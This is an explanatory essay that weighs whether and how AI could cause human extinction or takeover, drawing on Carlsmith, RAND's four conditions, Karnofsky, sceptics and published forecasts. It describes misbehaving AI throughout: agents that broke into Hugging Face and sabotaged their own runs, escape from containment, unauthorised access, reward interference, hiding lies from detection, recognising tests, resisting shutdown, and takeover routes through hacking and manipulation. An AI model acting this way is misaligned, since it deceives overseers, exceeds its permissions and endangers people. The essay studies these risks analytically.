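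AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide all of these. An AI that destroyed power grids or killed the people who run them would also destroy what keeps it running, unless machines could maintain the whole supply chain.

Electricity would run out first, because a data centre's backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a few days at most. Worn-out hardware would take longer to matter. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory. If every fault had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of those chips per year. Replacements depend on thousands of suppliers, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips.

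To survive without people, an AI would need machines that could mine, generate power, manufacture parts and repair one another. Today's robots are far from this and still struggle with tasks like loading a dishwasher. So for now, an AI that plans ahead and needs to keep running would almost certainly not deliberately cause human extinction or a permanent worldwide blackout.

It doesn't rule out damage by a system that doesn't plan ahead. An agent loses nothing from a power cut that comes after its task ends. NotPetya was malware that couldn't plan, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to ruin their own runs. A system could also misjudge what its data centre depends on, as human operators sometimes do. An escaped cyber weapon of the kind Dubber and Lazar describe might just keep attacking.

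Smaller-scale destruction is also possible, since a blackout in one country need not affect computers in another. An AI could also take control without destroying anything and keep people working. Carlsmith notes that it might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. He compares humanity's possible position to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

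The protection is also temporary, because an AI would have less need of people as companies built better robots and automated more factories.

### What extinction would require

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes a 2025 study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They expected to find that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

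The team studied nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out completely. One reason is that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

According to the team, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met all four of these conditions:

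- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can carry on without people to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

The second condition would probably require hacking or a handover of control, the third requires manipulation, and the fourth is the self-sufficiency problem. Extinction therefore seems to require much of what the three scenarios describe to happen at once, while a national catastrophe might require only one of them.

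The study is limited to the methods its authors thought of, and Carlsmith warns that any real case would probably involve factors we are in a very poor position to anticipate. The first condition also looks too strict. An AI that did not aim at extinction might still kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, or because people stood in its way. Vermeer himself thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

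### Required steps and alternative routes

People who agree about each obstacle can still disagree about the total risk. A few invented numbers, which are not estimates, show why.

Suppose a takeover requires four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. Now suppose any one of three routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. If they are fully correlated, so they all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 10%, the same as for a single route.

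Correlation has the opposite effect on an outcome that requires all three to succeed:

| Three scenarios with a 10% chance each (invented) | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 27% | 10% |
| All three succeed | 0.1% | 10% |

The links between the scenarios therefore matter most for the worst outcomes. If extinction requires success in all three, anything that makes them succeed together, such as a single AI that is very capable in all three areas, makes extinction much more likely.

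#### Why Steckler and Karnofsky disagree

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle to a military takeover is insurmountable, but argues that the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything an AI would need makes the worst scenarios improbable. The AI would have to want to take over and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He adds that the necessary changes would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger.

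In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, then stresses how many routes they could take. On that assumption, the failure of one route hardly matters, because the systems can try another.

Another invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose every route requires AI systems to turn against people and to coordinate with one another, and each of these two steps has a 50% chance. If both happen, three independent routes each have a 25% chance of succeeding. Granting the first two steps, as Karnofsky asks, gives a 58% chance that at least one route works. Including the chance of those steps lowers the figure to about 14%. Both calculations are correct, but the 58% applies only if AI systems do turn against people and coordinate.

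Steckler disagrees with Karnofsky about the arithmetic, and also thinks the individual routes are harder than Karnofsky does. Steckler's experience with military equipment is good evidence about the difficulty of controlling drones and robots, but weaker evidence about hacking civilian infrastructure.

In the same example, closing one of the three routes completely would reduce the total from 14% to 11%. Halving the chance that AI systems turn against people would reduce it to 7%. Work on a step that every route shares can therefore achieve more than a perfect defence against one route. However, it may be much easier to tell whether a defence works than whether a model is misaligned.

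Both ways of counting are easy to abuse. A sceptic can divide a story into eight steps, give each a 70% chance, which sounds generous, and get a 6% chance that the whole story happens. A pessimist can list twenty routes to catastrophe, give each only a 5% chance, and, by treating them as independent, get a 64% chance that at least one happens. Anyone shown such a total should ask whether the steps are really separate and the routes really independent.

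#### Carlsmith's own calculation

Carlsmith applied the method of required steps to the whole argument for catastrophe. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier statements are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
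3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

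Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to over 10% in May 2022. The first two statements look much more likely now than they did in 2021, because companies are racing to build such systems. Setting only those two to 100% gives about 10%. The result then depends on statements 3, 4 and 5, which concern how hard alignment is and whether people can stop a misbehaving system. Experts disagree most about these questions.

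### Three sceptical arguments

#### Intelligence is not power

The computer scientist Toby Walsh ranks five stories about human extinction in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). He puts Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment near the bottom. In it, an AI designed to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh objects that the story equates intelligence with power. Covering the planet with factories would require planning permission, and opponents would go to court and stand in front of the bulldozers. He argues that the world is full of such obstacles, which stop even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

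Friction is a good objection to any plan that requires land, materials and public consent, such as building a robot army. It is a weaker objection to hacking, because intruders such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the people behind NotPetya don't need anyone's consent. Walsh is right that intelligence does not automatically bring power, so Carlsmith's list of resources and limits is more useful than a general claim that a smarter being must win.

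Walsh gives the lowest ranking to the argument that we can't know how a superintelligence would kill us because we aren't intelligent enough to predict it. Even people who take the danger seriously have trouble being specific. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction, as writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

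A common reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. This is true when both players start with the same pieces, but a grandmaster who starts with only a king will lose to almost anybody. Whether an AI would win therefore depends on its starting resources as well as its intelligence. Carlsmith similarly warns against ruling out strategies too confidently, but also against assuming that an AI could have every physically possible ability.

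#### Science fiction that helps with recruitment

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who called the Hugging Face break-in negligence, told the Associated Press that the worst-case scenarios are "sci-fi". He said AI companies find them tempting because they help to recruit "certain types of folks".

He may be right about recruitment. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both joined Anthropic after publishing their arguments. But a company can benefit from a warning that is true. The explanation also fits some people badly, including Coxon, who gave up his job. Guerrero-Saade's complaint is a good reason not to accept a company's forecast on its authority alone, but it gives no reason to think any step in the scenarios is impossible.

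His opponents sometimes argue in the same way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to a well-known sceptical essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

#### Institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI like a separate species, and call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't mean its effects will be small.

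Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a new drug that an AI designs quickly still has to go through clinical trials. They criticise many AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same.

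They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks whose results a program can check and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap is real, it matters for all three scenarios, because no program can check whether an AI's attempt to deceive a government is going well.

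Slow institutions are good protection against armies handing control to AI, because that can't happen unless the institutions themselves change. They offer less protection against an AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. In computer security, they can even help the attacker by installing fixes late.

As well as relying on slowness, Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Readers can agree about resilience without sharing their view of superintelligence, because backups such as manual controls help no matter what causes a failure.

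### One decisive event or accumulating damage

Most stories about AI catastrophe end with a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. These harms would gradually weaken economies, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another, until an ordinary shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

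Harms could build up this way without any AI planning it or wanting power, so the self-sufficiency problem is no obstacle. Misuse and accidents would add to the harm, as well as autonomous action. The three scenarios would therefore matter even if none of them fully succeeded. A partly successful attack on hospitals, followed by a fraud that discredited an election, might leave a country less able to deal with the next crisis.

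Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, hopes that this view can reconcile researchers who worry mainly about extinction with those who worry mainly about present harms such as discrimination. The two groups often talk past each other, and public discussion usually treats their concerns as separate subjects. If present harms accumulate, reducing them also reduces the risk of a later collapse.

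The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much damage would be too much. Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each incident uses up 3% of a society's original capacity to cope and that people restore 2% before the next one. After 50 incidents, half the capacity is gone. If they restore the full 3% each time, there is no lasting damage.

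#### Whether people learn from incidents

Carlsmith describes a process that works in the opposite direction. An early failure by a weak system, which he calls a warning shot, may lead companies to withdraw products and governments to pass laws and reach international agreements. Society would then become safer with each incident. After several serious nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors, perhaps fewer than they should have.

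The Hugging Face incident fits his description closely. His 2021 examples of behaviour that should worry us included escaping from contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and interfering with rewards. People did react in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon resigned, with the chief executives of leading AI companies calling for a slowdown.

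Carlsmith gives three reasons why attention may not be enough. First, developers may correct only the behaviour they can see. If they penalise a system for lying, it might learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so there may be fewer warnings even if nobody has solved the problem. Newer models often recognise when researchers are testing them, which is some evidence for this. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings because they see less danger or want the profits, which puts pressure on more careful competitors to do the same.

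He compares the situation to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later. An AI incident is usually easier to trace to its cause than a flood or a heatwave, so people might react faster. But they may have much less time to react, particularly if AI speeds up its own development.

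### What the published probabilities mean

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news item, reports that he considered the risk from current models low. He is concerned about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports the figure as 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition that TMTPost does not mention. With that condition, someone who expected good safeguards could accept the figure and still think the actual risk was small.

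Other people have published much lower figures. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0% and 10%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in the past.

| Who | What would happen | By when | Probability |
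|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | 2070 | Over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Carlsmith's estimate includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone over the same period. Hubinger's percentage is similar to Carlsmith's but much more alarming, because it concerns a worse outcome and a much shorter time. The tournament's forecasters also answered before the rapid progress of the past four years.

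All of these estimates cover every way AI might cause the outcome, including engineered diseases and technologies nobody has invented yet. They don't show how much of the risk comes from hacking, robots or manipulation. Adding an estimate for each scenario to Hubinger's figure would count the same risk twice.

They are also judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from thousands of past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to estimate from. Even a safe decade would do little to show which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally credible. If the decade passes safely, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of having been right, down from 50%. We can get evidence about the individual steps sooner, such as whether agents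 resist being switched off or whether robots can repair one another, and learn much more from it.
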